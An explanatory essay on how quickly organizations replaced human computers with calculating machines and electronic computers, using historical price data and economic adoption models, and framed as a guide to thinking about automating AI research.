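# How Quickly Organizations Replaced Human Computers with Machines, and What This Suggests about Automating AI Research

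## What human computers did and which machines replaced them

A human computer was a person employed to calculate by fixed rules, usually in a team. Observatories, almanac offices, insurance companies, aircraft laboratories and weapons projects employed them, and until the middle of the twentieth century the word "computer" normally meant such a person. Kathleen Wicker, who went to work with one of the first electronic computers at the American aeronautics agency in the mid-1950s, recalled in an interview forty years later that she had hardly known what a computer was and "thought it was a woman." The National Women's History Museum quotes the interview in *Women and Computing*.

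Machines that could do some of this arithmetic were on sale in the nineteenth century, yet some organizations still employed human computers in the 1970s. How long did organizations keep human computers once a machine could do the same work more cheaply, and why? Similarly, if AI becomes able to do the work of AI researchers more cheaply, how long will laboratories keep employing people to do it?

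### Who calculated and who planned

Employers hired very different people as computers. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes Edwin Dunkin, who started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen. He worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, filling in printed forms to calculate the position of Mercury. His father had done similar work at home in Cornwall for the *Nautical Almanac*, the British navy's annual book of astronomical tables. By the 1890s observatories were recruiting women, chiefly because they could pay them less.

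Langley, a government aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, hired its first five human computers, all women, in 1935. Most of the hundreds who followed had degrees. In the 1940s a junior computer there earned $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600, according to *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012). The Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 as a relief scheme for the unemployed, had about 450 people at its peak, most of them unskilled.

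Other people planned the human computers' work. In the best-known scheme, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out in 1791 to produce some 200,000 logarithms, using a method he took from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight "algebraicists" turned them into numerical steps, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the adding and subtracting. Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, used the project as his main example in *On the Division of Mental Labour*, a chapter of his 1832 treatise on manufactures, and proposed that a machine could replace the workers who did the arithmetic. Daston thinks the algebraicists deserve more attention than they get because, like later programmers, they broke a formula into steps that a person or machine could follow without understanding the formula.

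The Tables Project took this furthest. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician with a doctorate, led a planning committee that wrote the procedures, and the staff worked in groups by arithmetic operation. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so the planners had them write positive values in black pencil and negative values in red. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, a sign on the wall listed the rules, with black plus black making black, red plus red making red, and a sheet with one of each going to another group.

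Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) defined a human computer as someone following fixed rules, who "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". This definition fits the adders in New York better than the women at Langley. The historian Paul Ceruzzi studied a 1942 memorandum on Langley's computing groups, written by a representative of the Curtiss aircraft company, and concluded that the job took skill and judgement, according to Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018). The women smoothed, plotted and interpolated wind-tunnel data, and knew how to organize a long calculation so that it went quickly and without mistakes. A machine able to follow fixed rules could therefore do nearly all of some human computers' work but only part of others'.

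### A calculation on a sheet

Planners usually laid out a calculation as a grid. The left-hand column listed the steps, and the computer filled in the columns to the right, one for each starting value. David Alan Grier, the historian who wrote the standard book on the occupation, described this grid in *documenting or diagramming human computation*, a 2017 mailing-list exchange that began with a query from Fishwick. Grier found that supervisors put the sheets in a central place and computers picked the ones they wanted. He found no office where sheets passed from desk to desk as on an assembly line. Computers rarely had to make decisions while filling in a sheet, because most of the procedures were forms of interpolation, which means estimating a value between two entries in a table.

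Interpolation mattered because people took sines, logarithms and planetary positions from printed tables, and no table could list every value. It also saved labour in making the tables. Herbert Rice, an assistant in the American almanac office, advised in his manual *The Theory and Practice of Interpolation* (1899) that a difficult function be calculated directly only at every fourth degree. Using interpolation to halve the gaps three times and divide them into thirds once gave a value for every sixth of a degree, so only one entry in 24 needed the full calculation.

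Rice's rule for a value halfway between two entries uses second differences. Subtract each entry from the next to get the first differences, then subtract each of those from the next. If F₀ and F₁ are the neighbouring entries and D₀ and D₁ the second differences opposite them, then

F(halfway) = (F₀ + F₁)/2 − ⅛ × (D₀ + D₁)/2

The first part is the midpoint of a straight line between the two entries. The second corrects for the bend of the curve. Rice worked an example with logarithms of sines at intervals of two degrees (such tables add 10 to each logarithm to avoid negative numbers). Set out as a computing sheet, two of his values look like this:

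| Step | For 33° | For 35° |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the entry before | 9.72421 | 9.74756 |
| 2. Copy the entry after | 9.74756 | 9.76922 |
| 3. Add lines 1 and 2; halve | 9.735885 | 9.758390 |
| 4. Copy the second difference opposite line 1 | −0.00189 | −0.00169 |
| 5. Copy the second difference opposite line 2 | −0.00169 | −0.00154 |
| 6. Add lines 4 and 5; halve | −0.001790 | −0.001615 |
| 7. Divide line 6 by 8 | −0.000224 | −0.000202 |
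| 8. Subtract line 7 from line 3; round to five places | 9.73611 | 9.75859 |

Nobody filling in this sheet needs to know what a sine is.

The oldest safeguard against mistakes was to do every calculation twice. Prony's workers calculated in duplicate, and at the *Nautical Almanac* in the eighteenth century a "computer" and an "anti-computer" each worked through the month's figures before a "comparer" checked them. Babbage noticed that two people working from the same data tend to make the same errors. By about 1870, according to Grier, good practice had shifted to checking by a different method, usually by taking differences. With the new values in place, the second differences in Rice's table from 32° to 36° change smoothly, from −45 to −42 to −40 in the last decimal place. Had the computer written 9.73621 for 33°, they would have been −65, −32 and −40, and the jump would have led a checker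 to the error. Junior staff could do the subtractions, but the planners read the results and decided what to do about them.

### What each machine did and what it left to people

A desk calculator, such as a Marchant or a Friden, does one arithmetic operation at a time. On the sheet above, it would have done the adding, subtracting and dividing, while the operator still looked up the entries, keyed them in, wrote down each result and followed the steps in order. Psychologists who tested operators of calculating machines on the French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers, and thought nobody could sustain the attention required without rest. Daston even suggests that such machines may have increased the number of people in large-scale calculation. Her evidence comes mostly from the correspondence of one almanac office and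 the practice of one railway, so it supports the claim that people stayed more strongly than the claim that their numbers rose.

Punched-card machines read numbers from cards and sort, add or multiply them in batches. *Wallace J. Eckert and IBM Develop the First Interconnected Machines*, an account of scientific work at Columbia University in 1933 and 1934, describes the IBM 285 tabulator, which handled up to 150 cards a minute and which users set up by plugging wires into a board. Operators had to punch each number onto a card, but they didn't have to key it again for each operation. A plan to calculate the Moon's positions for the *Nautical Almanac* this way called for twelve million figures on 300,000 cards. The head of accounting at a French railway estimated that one operator could punch at most 300 cards a day. At that rate, one operator would have needed 1,000 working days to punch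 the cards, while a tabulator as fast as the 285 could have read them all in about 33 hours. The machines also required more planning. Leslie Comrie, the almanac's superintendent, estimated that preparing work for the machines and their operators made up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. One job that he had formerly given to a single man with a few words of instruction now went to six or seven people with more than a hundred sets of instructions.

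Analogue computers avoid arithmetic. Engineers build a physical model, usually electrical, that obeys the same equations as the thing they are studying, and then measure it. *Perpetually Laborious* (Tympas, 2003) traces the ones that power engineers used to plan transmission networks, from a wooden table fitted with electrical resistances in 1916 to the first room-sized "network analyzer" in 1929. In the mid-1920s, two crews of three men had worked for months with adding machines on the electrification of a Virginia railroad, stopping every few weeks to check each other's results. An analyzer removed that arithmetic, but people still had to build and maintain the model, set it up for each case, and carry data and results back and forth. It was also useful for only one family of problems.

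Tympas argues that analyzers never ended the shortage of computing labour, because engineers who could calculate one network went on to build a more complicated one. Economists would call this a demand response, in which people buy more of something when its price falls. His sources are largely articles by engineers presenting a new machine, who had an incentive to exaggerate how bad things were before it. The story of the two crews, for example, comes from an electrical manufacturer's own magazine. Still, the pattern recurs in these sources over several decades.

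The stored-program computer differs from all of these because it holds its instructions in memory and runs a whole calculation unattended. It does the work of both the desk calculator and its operator, including copying each result to the next line. Turing described it as a machine meant to carry out any operation that a human computer could. People still did the work before and after the calculation. Grace Hopper wrote in *The Education of a Computer* (1952) that the machine relieved mathematicians of arithmetic and turned them into programmers. Hopper (1955) wrote that before any programming began, someone had to choose the method of approximation, work out the effect of rounding errors, set the tolerances and draw a diagram of the operations. Most of these tasks resemble the work of Prony's algebraicists. In Hopper's judgement, the computer could not help with them.

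### Tasks, jobs and the replacement lag

Automating a task therefore does not necessarily end a job. At Langley the job had three main parts: reading instrument records from film, calculating, and plotting the results. If a machine only calculates, the laboratory still needs people to read the film and plot the results until those tasks are automated too. A person's job can also change, as it did for the Langley computers who took up programming. And a unit can close while its members stay employed. *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson* (May 1958) announced the end of the West Area Computers, Langley's segregated group of African-American women, and listed their new posts in wind-tunnel sections and other branches, including a computing branch.

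For this reason "when machines replaced human computers" can mean any of four dates:

- the first working machine, when someone showed that a machine could do the calculation at all;
- the date machine work became cheaper than human work for that kind of calculation;
- routine use, when a particular organization began to send its ordinary work to the machine;
- the end of the human staff, when that organization no longer employed people to do the calculation.

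Accounts often fail to separate when the first machines worked, when they became cheaper than human computers, and when the computing staffs disappeared. Amy Shell-Gellasch, who reviewed Grier's book for the Mathematical Association of America, wrote that electronic computers had replaced the large computing offices within two decades of the Second World War. That period starts around the first working machines and ends around the time the last staffs disappeared, but it doesn't show when the machines became cheaper.

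How slowly scientists seem to have adopted calculating machines depends heavily on the starting date. Thomas de Colmar invented the Arithmometer, the first calculating machine to sell in any number, in 1820. According to a French survey of 1933, scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with pencil and printed tables, so measured from 1820 they look more than a century slow. But makers sold only about 500 Arithmometers up to 1865, and even in the 1870s the insurance firms that bought most of them complained of frequent breakdowns, so working without a machine may have been sensible for much of that century.

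The replacement lag is the number of years from when a machine became cheaper than people for a kind of work to when the staff who did that work were gone. It includes the years before the machine was in routine use, which show how slowly the organization adopted it, and the years afterward when people still calculated alongside it. Either part can have causes unrelated to the machine's quality. For example, desk calculators were fairly common by the late 1930s, but the Tables Project did most of its sums with pencil and paper because, according to an NSA account, its purpose was to employ as many people as possible.

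End dates are the hardest to establish. Langley's human computers worked into the 1970s according to McLennan and Gainer, but into the 1980s according to another NASA page, and the estimated lag differs by the same amount. Each case history below reports as many of the four dates as the sources allow.

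## Price records: when machine calculation became cheaper

To find when the replacement lag began, we need to know the cost of the same arithmetic by hand, on a desk calculator and on later machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles the longest record of this kind, with prices and speeds for 253 devices.

Nordhaus measured speed against a person with pencil and paper, whose speed he set to 1. Such a person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He then worked out what an hour on each machine cost its owner:

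cost of an hour = price × (10% interest + 10% depreciation) ÷ 2,000 + running costs

Interest is what the money tied up in the machine could have earned elsewhere, depreciation is the value the machine loses each year, and 2,000 hours is about a year of eight-hour workdays. Dividing the hourly cost by the number of operations per hour gives the cost per operation. For example, ENIAC, an electronic computer the US Army began using in 1946, cost $487,000. Interest and depreciation came to $97,400 a year, or $48.70 an hour.

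Until the 1940s productivity in computing grew by about 3 per cent a year, roughly as fast as in the rest of the economy. Costs then began to fall much faster. In a statistical test, 1944 fits best as the start of this faster decline, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a computation fell by 31 per cent a year (37 per cent as a logarithmic rate), so each year a dollar bought about 45 per cent more arithmetic.

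The break shows when the rapid fall began. To see when machines undercut people, one has to compare the costs of individual methods.

### What each method cost

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the study, lists costs for each machine. Its text gives depreciation as 20 per cent a year, but the listed costs match the 10 per cent rate used in the later version. The table below uses these costs to price a fixed amount of arithmetic that would take a person about 7,500 hours by hand. The times are calculated from the speed ratings in the same list.

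| Method | Year | Time | Cost in 1996 dollars | Work per dollar (Marchant = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1890 | 7,500 hours | 16,400 | 0.6 |
| IBM 601 punched-card multiplier | 1933 | 200 hours | 2,480 | 3.7 |
| Marchant desk calculator | 1935 | 1,600 hours | 9,250 | 1 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | 85 hours | 15,200 | 0.6 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | 11 minutes | 65 | 140 |
| IBM 604 electronic calculator | 1948 | 18 minutes | 15 | 630 |
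| UNIVAC I | 1951 | 3 minutes | 25 | 360 |
| IBM 650 | 1953 | 17 minutes | 33 | 280 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 11 seconds | 3.10 | 3,000 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 3 seconds | 1.26 | 7,300 |

The ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. AI Impacts, in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), warned that the costs in a 2001 draft of the study differed from those in other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. Different units probably explain the gap. Other sources divide a machine's purchase price by its speed, while Nordhaus divides the cost of one second of use, which his formula sets at one 36-millionth of the price. This difference doesn't affect the ratios in the last column.

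At the same wage, calculating with the Marchant cost roughly a quarter as much as calculating by hand. The table shows less than a twofold difference because the two rows use wages from different years. Almost all the cost of working with a desk calculator was the operator's pay, about 53 cents an hour in 1935, and at that wage the hand calculation would have cost about $40,000. Adding machines had a similar advantage by about 1905. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to add and list a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the company's machine. The test was advertising, however, and speed depended heavily on the operator. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan needed 120 seconds.

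A desk calculator still needed an operator, so this early saving made human computers more productive without removing them. Replacing them required a machine that could run a calculation unattended for less than the cost of an operator with a Marchant desk calculator. By 1944 the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator, could run unattended, but each calculation cost more because the machine was about 19 times as fast as an operator with a Marchant and cost about 32 times as much per hour. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes instead of moving parts, was so much faster that each calculation cost about 140 times less than with a Marchant.

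### Grosch's figures and the cost of an idle machine

Herbert Grosch, an American computing specialist, made the same comparison in a 1953 article. *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, quotes the passage. Grosch wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator had risen in cost from one cent to about four, while a large machine could do a million in an hour for $400. Each multiplication on the machine cost 0.04 cents, a hundredth of the cost on a desk calculator.

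That assumes a full hour's work. Someone who rents the machine for an hour pays $400 however little it does, so the unit cost rises as the work shrinks:

| Multiplications in the hour | Share of capacity | Cost of each on the machine | Cost of each at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.04 cents | 4 cents |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.4 cents | 4 cents |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4 cents | 4 cents |
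| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40 cents | 4 cents |

The machine breaks even at 10,000 multiplications an hour, or 1 per cent of its capacity.

Grosch's four cents seems high for the multiplication alone. In Nordhaus's list, a Marchant operator multiplies once every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, which at four cents each would come to $14.40 an hour, several times an operator's pay. Grosch probably included copying, checking and overheads. If an operator instead cost $2 an hour and did nothing but multiply, each multiplication would cost about 0.56 cents, and the machine, at $400 an hour, would break even at 72,000 multiplications an hour, still only 7 per cent of its capacity.

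The $400 doesn't look deliberately low. A UNIVAC I, one of the first large computers on the market, could do 1.9 million multiplications an hour and cost about $90 an hour by the formula above. Grosch may have added staff or a profit margin, but the passage doesn't itemize the charge or mention programming or data preparation. On a job of 100,000 multiplications, the machine would save $3,960 before set-up costs.

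A break-even point that was low in percentage terms could still mean a lot of work. At $2 an hour, $400 would pay 200 operators for an hour, and an organization that rented such a machine full-time would have needed about that much work to justify it. Later machines came in smaller sizes. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a table of early computer prices, lists monthly rents of $25,000 for the UNIVAC I, $9,000 for the IBM 650 and $1,600 for the IBM 1620 of 1959. At $2 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, those rents equal the pay of about 75, 27 and 5 operators. So an office with ten human computers could hardly justify a whole machine before about 1960.

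A small office could have bought time on another organization's computer. At Grosch's prices, 20 operators doing 50 multiplications an hour each would cost $320 for an eight-hour day. The large machine would do the same 8,000 multiplications in half a minute, for $3.20. Whether machine calculation was cheaper for a small office therefore depended on whether anyone nearby sold computer time in small amounts.

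Grosch also proposed a rule, later called Grosch's law, that to calculate ten times as cheaply one must calculate a hundred times as fast. If so, the largest machines offered the cheapest arithmetic, and organizations with little work had to pay more for each operation. Kenneth Knight, then at the RAND Corporation, tested this in the 1960s and found that for scientific work a computer's power rose with its cost raised to an exponent of 1.92, close to the 2 in Grosch's law. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) fitted a similar model to Knight's published data and got an exponent of 3.56. Both results favour large machines, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

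### How far prices fell afterwards

Knight's data are also the main record of prices after machine calculation became cheaper. They cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. For each computer, he estimated how many standard operations it did per second and how many seconds of use a dollar bought. He based the standard operation on the mix of instructions in about 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. His score also accounts for memory and the time a processor spent waiting for input or output.

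Knight estimated that the number of scientific operations a dollar bought grew by 81 per cent a year between 1950 and 1962. Nordhaus's costs imply slower growth, with a dollar buying 20 times as much arithmetic on the IBM 7090 in 1959 as on the UNIVAC I in 1951, or 45 per cent more each year. McCallum's table, which takes its scores for both machines largely from Knight, gives a factor of about 130, or 84 per cent a year. Most of the difference between Nordhaus and McCallum comes from how they rate the machines' power, since their prices differ much less.

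Even in the slower series, the IBM 360/65 of 1965 did about 300,000 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Marchant had in 1935. Laboratories that still kept people at desk calculators in the mid-1960s must have had a reason other than the unit cost of arithmetic.

These series aren't independent. McCallum drew on Knight, and Nordhaus drew on both. The Shape of Code points out that Knight never explained where he got his rental prices. Manufacturers may also have charged some customers less than the list price. Grosch's figures provide a separate check, although he worked with large computers for a living and had some reason to make them look good.

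### What the prices leave out

Nordhaus acknowledges that his estimates leave out the costs and benefits of complements such as software and input and output equipment. He considers his estimates for years before 1945 "subject to large errors". He found data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but thought both the price and the speed were reasonably reliable for only 12. Figures for early machines differ between sources by as much as a factor of three.

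Errors of that size matter a great deal for the 1930s, because the IBM 601 appears 3.7 times cheaper than the Marchant, which is barely more than the possible error. The 601's cost also leaves out the people who punched the cards. The machine could multiply about 600 times an hour. If each multiplication needed a new card, keeping the machine busy for eight hours would have taken 16 punch operators, at the French railway's estimate of 300 cards a day for each. Their wages would have cancelled the saving. Punched cards were therefore probably cheaper only when an organization reused the same cards many times or already had them for another purpose.

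The electronic machines had a much larger cost advantage. The 2002 list includes only about $2 an hour for running ENIAC, hardly enough to pay two people. Suppose that staff, power and repairs actually came to $200 an hour, and that breakdowns and idle time left only a quarter of the 2,000 hours for useful work. A useful hour would then have cost nearly $1,000 instead of $51, but the arithmetic itself would still have cost about a seventh as much on ENIAC as on the Marchant.

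Programming costs are harder to account for because they depended on the problem. An engineer who wanted a single calculation needed a program written for it, just as someone computing a table with a million entries did. For the single calculation, an operator with a Marchant desk calculator could remain cheaper however far the price of machine arithmetic fell.

### A range of dates

The earliest defensible date for machines becoming cheaper than people at large, repetitive calculations is 1946. But ENIAC was a single machine that belonged to the Army, so almost nobody else could benefit from its lower price. IBM's 604 followed in 1948, but it could perform only a short series of steps for each card, and people still had to punch and handle the cards. From 1951 an organization with enough money could buy a UNIVAC I, which ran whole calculations from a stored program. By 1953 Grosch treated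 a hundredfold difference in price as common knowledge. Buyers soon responded, and American investment in computing equipment rose from $10 million a year in 1953 to $100 million in 1956, according to a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (1961).

Machine calculation therefore became cheaper than human calculation between 1946 and 1953 for organizations with enough work for a hundred or more human computers. For small offices that could not buy machine time by the hour, this happened later, in some cases not until about 1960. So a large laboratory that still employed human computers in 1970 was doing so 17 to 24 years after a machine could do their arithmetic more cheaply.

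## Economic theory: why a cheaper machine may not be adopted at once

Economists have studied the slow adoption of farm machines, factory motors and office computers, and several of their explanations could also apply to the replacement of human computers. Some describe rational delay, in which an organization saves money by keeping its old method a while longer. Others describe friction, in which an organization loses money by delaying because its managers don't know about the new method or its staff can't or won't change how they work.

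Early research on adoption emphasized lack of information. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed rose along an S-shaped curve in one state after another. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield attributed such curves to word of mouth. If a share P of firms already uses a machine, and users and non-users meet at random, adoption grows in proportion to P × (1 − P). Growth is slow at first because few firms can pass on the news, fastest when half have adopted, and slow again when few are left to hear it.

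Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls why he doubted this explanation. Hybrid corn needed more fertilizer and water, so a farmer might have to buy tanks and dig wells. After a failed harvest, he also needed cash for new seed. Some farmers could know all about hybrid corn and still do better without it. David calls them "rational non-adopters".

### Set-up costs and the size of a job

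David developed his alternative in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn harvesting machine, in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper saved wages on every acre but cost the same however much grain a farmer grew, so it paid only above a certain acreage:

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ wages saved per acre

Farmers with more grain were the first to buy reapers. Others followed as reapers became cheaper relative to wages and after Cyrus McCormick patented an improved design in 1845.

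A computer user faces a similar threshold because of the set-up cost. Someone has to analyse the problem, write the program and test it, however many multiplications follow. Moving a job to the machine pays when

number of operations × saving per operation > set-up cost

At Grosch's 1953 prices, a multiplication cost 4 cents at a desk and 0.04 cents on a large computer, a saving of 3.96 cents. If programming a job costs $500, an illustrative figure, the computer is cheaper only if the job has more than about 12,600 multiplications. The table repeats the calculation for cheaper programming and for a lower desk cost of 0.56 cents, which counts only an operator's pay.

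| Programming cost | Break-even job if a desk multiplication costs 4 cents | Break-even job if it costs 0.56 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 12,600 | 96,000 |
| $50 | 1,260 | 9,600 |
| $5 | 126 | 960 |

If a laboratory reuses a program, the savings from every run count toward recovering its cost. A program that costs $500 and uses 1,300 multiplications to process each set of wind-tunnel readings would pay for itself on the tenth set.

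The threshold falls in proportion to the cost of programming, but cheaper arithmetic hardly affects it. Even if machine multiplication had been free, the threshold would have fallen only from 12,600 to 12,500. The steep fall in the price of machine arithmetic after 1953 therefore gave laboratories little new reason to move small jobs from human computers to machines. Compilers, which translate formulas into machine instructions, and libraries of ready-made routines gave them a better reason by making programming cheaper.

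David's model also shows how adoption can be gradual even if everyone is fully informed. At any moment, the share of users who adopt is the share whose needs exceed the threshold. Suppose half of a laboratory's jobs have more than 1,000 multiplications, and the sizes follow a spread that David uses, the log-logistic distribution, in its simplest form. Then

share of jobs worth programming = 1 ÷ (1 + threshold ÷ 1,000)

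With a desk cost of 4 cents, 7 per cent of the jobs are worth moving if programming costs $500, 44 per cent if it costs $50, and 89 per cent if it costs $5. Because the few largest jobs contain much of the arithmetic, a laboratory could do most of its multiplications by machine while its staff still handled most of its requests.

If the threshold falls by a steady percentage each year, this share rises along the same S-shaped curve that Mansfield attributed to word of mouth. We therefore can't infer from the shape of an adoption curve how well informed managers were.

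If set-up costs were the main reason for delay, laboratories would have moved large tables and repeated data processing to the machine first and kept people for one-off calculations. Small offices would also have switched later than large ones, except perhaps where they could share machines. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that a surprising number of small farmers were among the early buyers of reapers, because neighbours shared the machines or paid each other for their use. Offices could likewise avoid buying a whole machine by paying for computer time by the hour, but they still had to pay for programming unless they shared programs too.

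### Waiting for a better machine

A machine that already saves money may still be a bad purchase if a much cheaper one is coming. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that expectations about future machines strongly influence buyers. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modelled how firms make this decision and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

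David and Olsen worked out the rule for a fully informed buyer in 1984. By waiting a year, the buyer loses a year's savings but keeps the interest on the purchase price and avoids the fall in the machine's value. So the buyer should purchase only when

yearly saving ≥ interest on the price + expected fall in the price

Faster technical progress can slow adoption for a time, because a laboratory may gain by waiting for a lower price. At 10 per cent interest, a laboratory should buy a $100,000 machine that saves $10,000 a year if the machine's price is stable. If the price is likely to fall by 31 per cent a year, as Nordhaus found the cost of a computation did after 1945, the machine has to save $41,000 a year to cover both the interest and the first year's fall in price. A laboratory that would save $20,000 a year should wait two years, until the price is about $48,000.

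But waiting for lower prices can explain only about four years of a replacement lag, not 17 or 24. At these rates, a buyer who expects prices to fall requires a yearly saving about four times as large, relative to the price, as a buyer who expects prices to stay the same. A price that falls by 31 per cent a year drops to a quarter of its original level in just under four years. This calculation assumes that the machine never wears out and that the yearly saving stays the same.

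Renting makes little difference to this. A manufacturer who expects a machine to lose value will charge a rent that covers the loss, so comparing the rent with wages already accounts for it. If a laboratory would save money at the current rent, its only strong reason left to wait is that it may have to rewrite its programs for the next model.

If a laboratory was waiting for a better machine, we would expect it to keep its human computers, avoid long commitments and order a machine soon after a much better model appeared.

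### Redesigning the work

A buyer also has to work out how to use the machine. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call this co-invention. It consists of users' own experiments and discoveries, and a new technology has little economic value without it. They studied how large American organizations moved from mainframes (large central computers) to networks of smaller machines. Their surveys covered 12,545 computing sites from 1989 to 1994, close to 60 per cent of all such users in the country.

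The organizations with the most complicated and most disliked systems switched to the new machines last, even though they had the most to gain. Scientific and engineering sites moved early because they mainly needed fast calculation, and few other people's jobs depended on how the system worked. Banks, insurers and local governments had to redesign procedures that many employees used every day. The expected wait before installing a first new machine differed by more than 25 per cent between scientific sites and these complicated sites.

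Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested whether computing departments were obstructing the change to protect their positions. Departments that had written much of their own software had the most expertise to lose. At sites with complicated systems, a typical increase in the share of such software lengthened the expected wait before starting the change by 10 to 15 per cent, but it didn't noticeably delay the removal of the last mainframe. A department defending its position should have been slow to finish as well, whereas one that had to learn how to rewrite its programs could move quickly once it had learned. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore weakly prefer the explanation that these departments needed time to rewrite software specific to their organization. Few sites had finished by 1994, so the evidence about finishing is less precise than the evidence about starting.

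Human computers in laboratories did the kind of work that sites in this study moved to new computers first, which suggests that laboratories should have replaced them faster than insurers replaced their clerks. The comparison is loose, however, because those sites were replacing one computer with another and already employed programmers, while a laboratory in 1953 often had to train its first programmers.

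Factory electrification took much longer. According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided about 80 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories at the turn of the century. Electric motors provided about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory floor.

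David made this history famous in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* gives his main reason for the delay as "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose a steam-driven factory costs $10,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $7,000 a year to run plus $4,000 a year to pay for the new building and motors. The owner should keep the steam plant until it wears out, even though nobody would build another. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners may also have struggled to imagine a factory arranged around electric motors. That would be friction, and it could have produced the same 45-year delay.

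David's reason applies only weakly to human computers. A factory owner has already paid for the steam engine, but a laboratory pays its human computers every month and can stop as soon as it no longer needs them. Its sunk costs are mostly training and a few desk calculators. The comparison with electrification therefore probably overstates how long a laboratory could have benefited from keeping its human computers.

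Redesign can also make a new technology look useless at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, describe a company that wants to sell online. Its employees spend time writing software, changing procedures and teaching customers to order over the internet, and meanwhile they produce less of what the company sells. Accountants record the wages but not the value of the new procedures, so measured productivity falls. Later the procedures raise sales, and productivity seems to jump. For one kind of equipment, the error in measured growth is

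true growth − measured growth = (v − 1) × i × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here v is the total value created for each dollar spent on equipment, including training and new procedures, and i is spending on the equipment as a share of output. Suppose v is 2 and i is 2 per cent. If investment grows by 30 per cent a year and the capital stock by 10 per cent, measured productivity growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If investment later grows by 5 per cent a year and the capital stock by 15 per cent, measured growth is 0.2 points too high.

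Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that counting the hidden investments tied to computers and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent. They inferred these investments from share prices, so the estimate depends on investors having valued the companies correctly.

In a computing office, the hidden investment would be mostly staff time. If five of 25 human computers spend a year learning to program, the office completes a fifth less work that year, so its cost per calculation rises just after it acquires a cheaper machine. Its staff may even grow for a while as people repeat the machine's calculations to check them.

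### Steps that still need people

Once the machine is working, its effect depends on how much of the job it does. Computer scientists usually call the formula for this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose that processing one wind-tunnel test takes 40 hours, with 32 spent on arithmetic and eight on reading film and plotting results, so s is 0.8. A machine that calculates 100 times as fast cuts the arithmetic to about 19 minutes, but the whole job still takes 8.3 hours, which is only 4.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine would make the job only 5 times as fast, because reading film and plotting, now the bottleneck tasks, would still take eight hours.

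Programming can limit the speed-up too. If each test also needs four hours of programming and checking, the job takes 12.3 hours and the speed-up falls to 3.2.

The same reasoning applies to costs. Bresnahan and Greenstein report that in the years they had figures for, from the late 1970s on, equipment made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical central computing facility's budget. If the equipment had been free, and staff and other expenses had stayed the same, the budget would have fallen by no more than a quarter.

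For human computers, this means that machines could take over the arithmetic years before the jobs disappeared. An automatic film reader or plotter would then reduce the remaining staff, but a faster computer would hardly do so. The formula assumes that the organization keeps all the old steps, though, and co-invention can remove some of them. For example, if an instrument records its readings directly on punched cards, nobody has to read film.

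### More orders when calculation gets cheaper

A laboratory may also order more calculations once each one costs less. The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the best-known early version of this argument in 1865, when he wrote that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. In David and Olsen's model, a firm also produces more after automation lowers the cost of each extra unit.

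More output doesn't necessarily mean more employees, because each unit now takes less labour. The effect on staff is

new staff ÷ old staff = (new hours per calculation ÷ old hours) × (new orders ÷ old orders)

If a desk calculator halves the hours each calculation takes, the staff stays the same size when orders for calculations double and grows by half when they triple.

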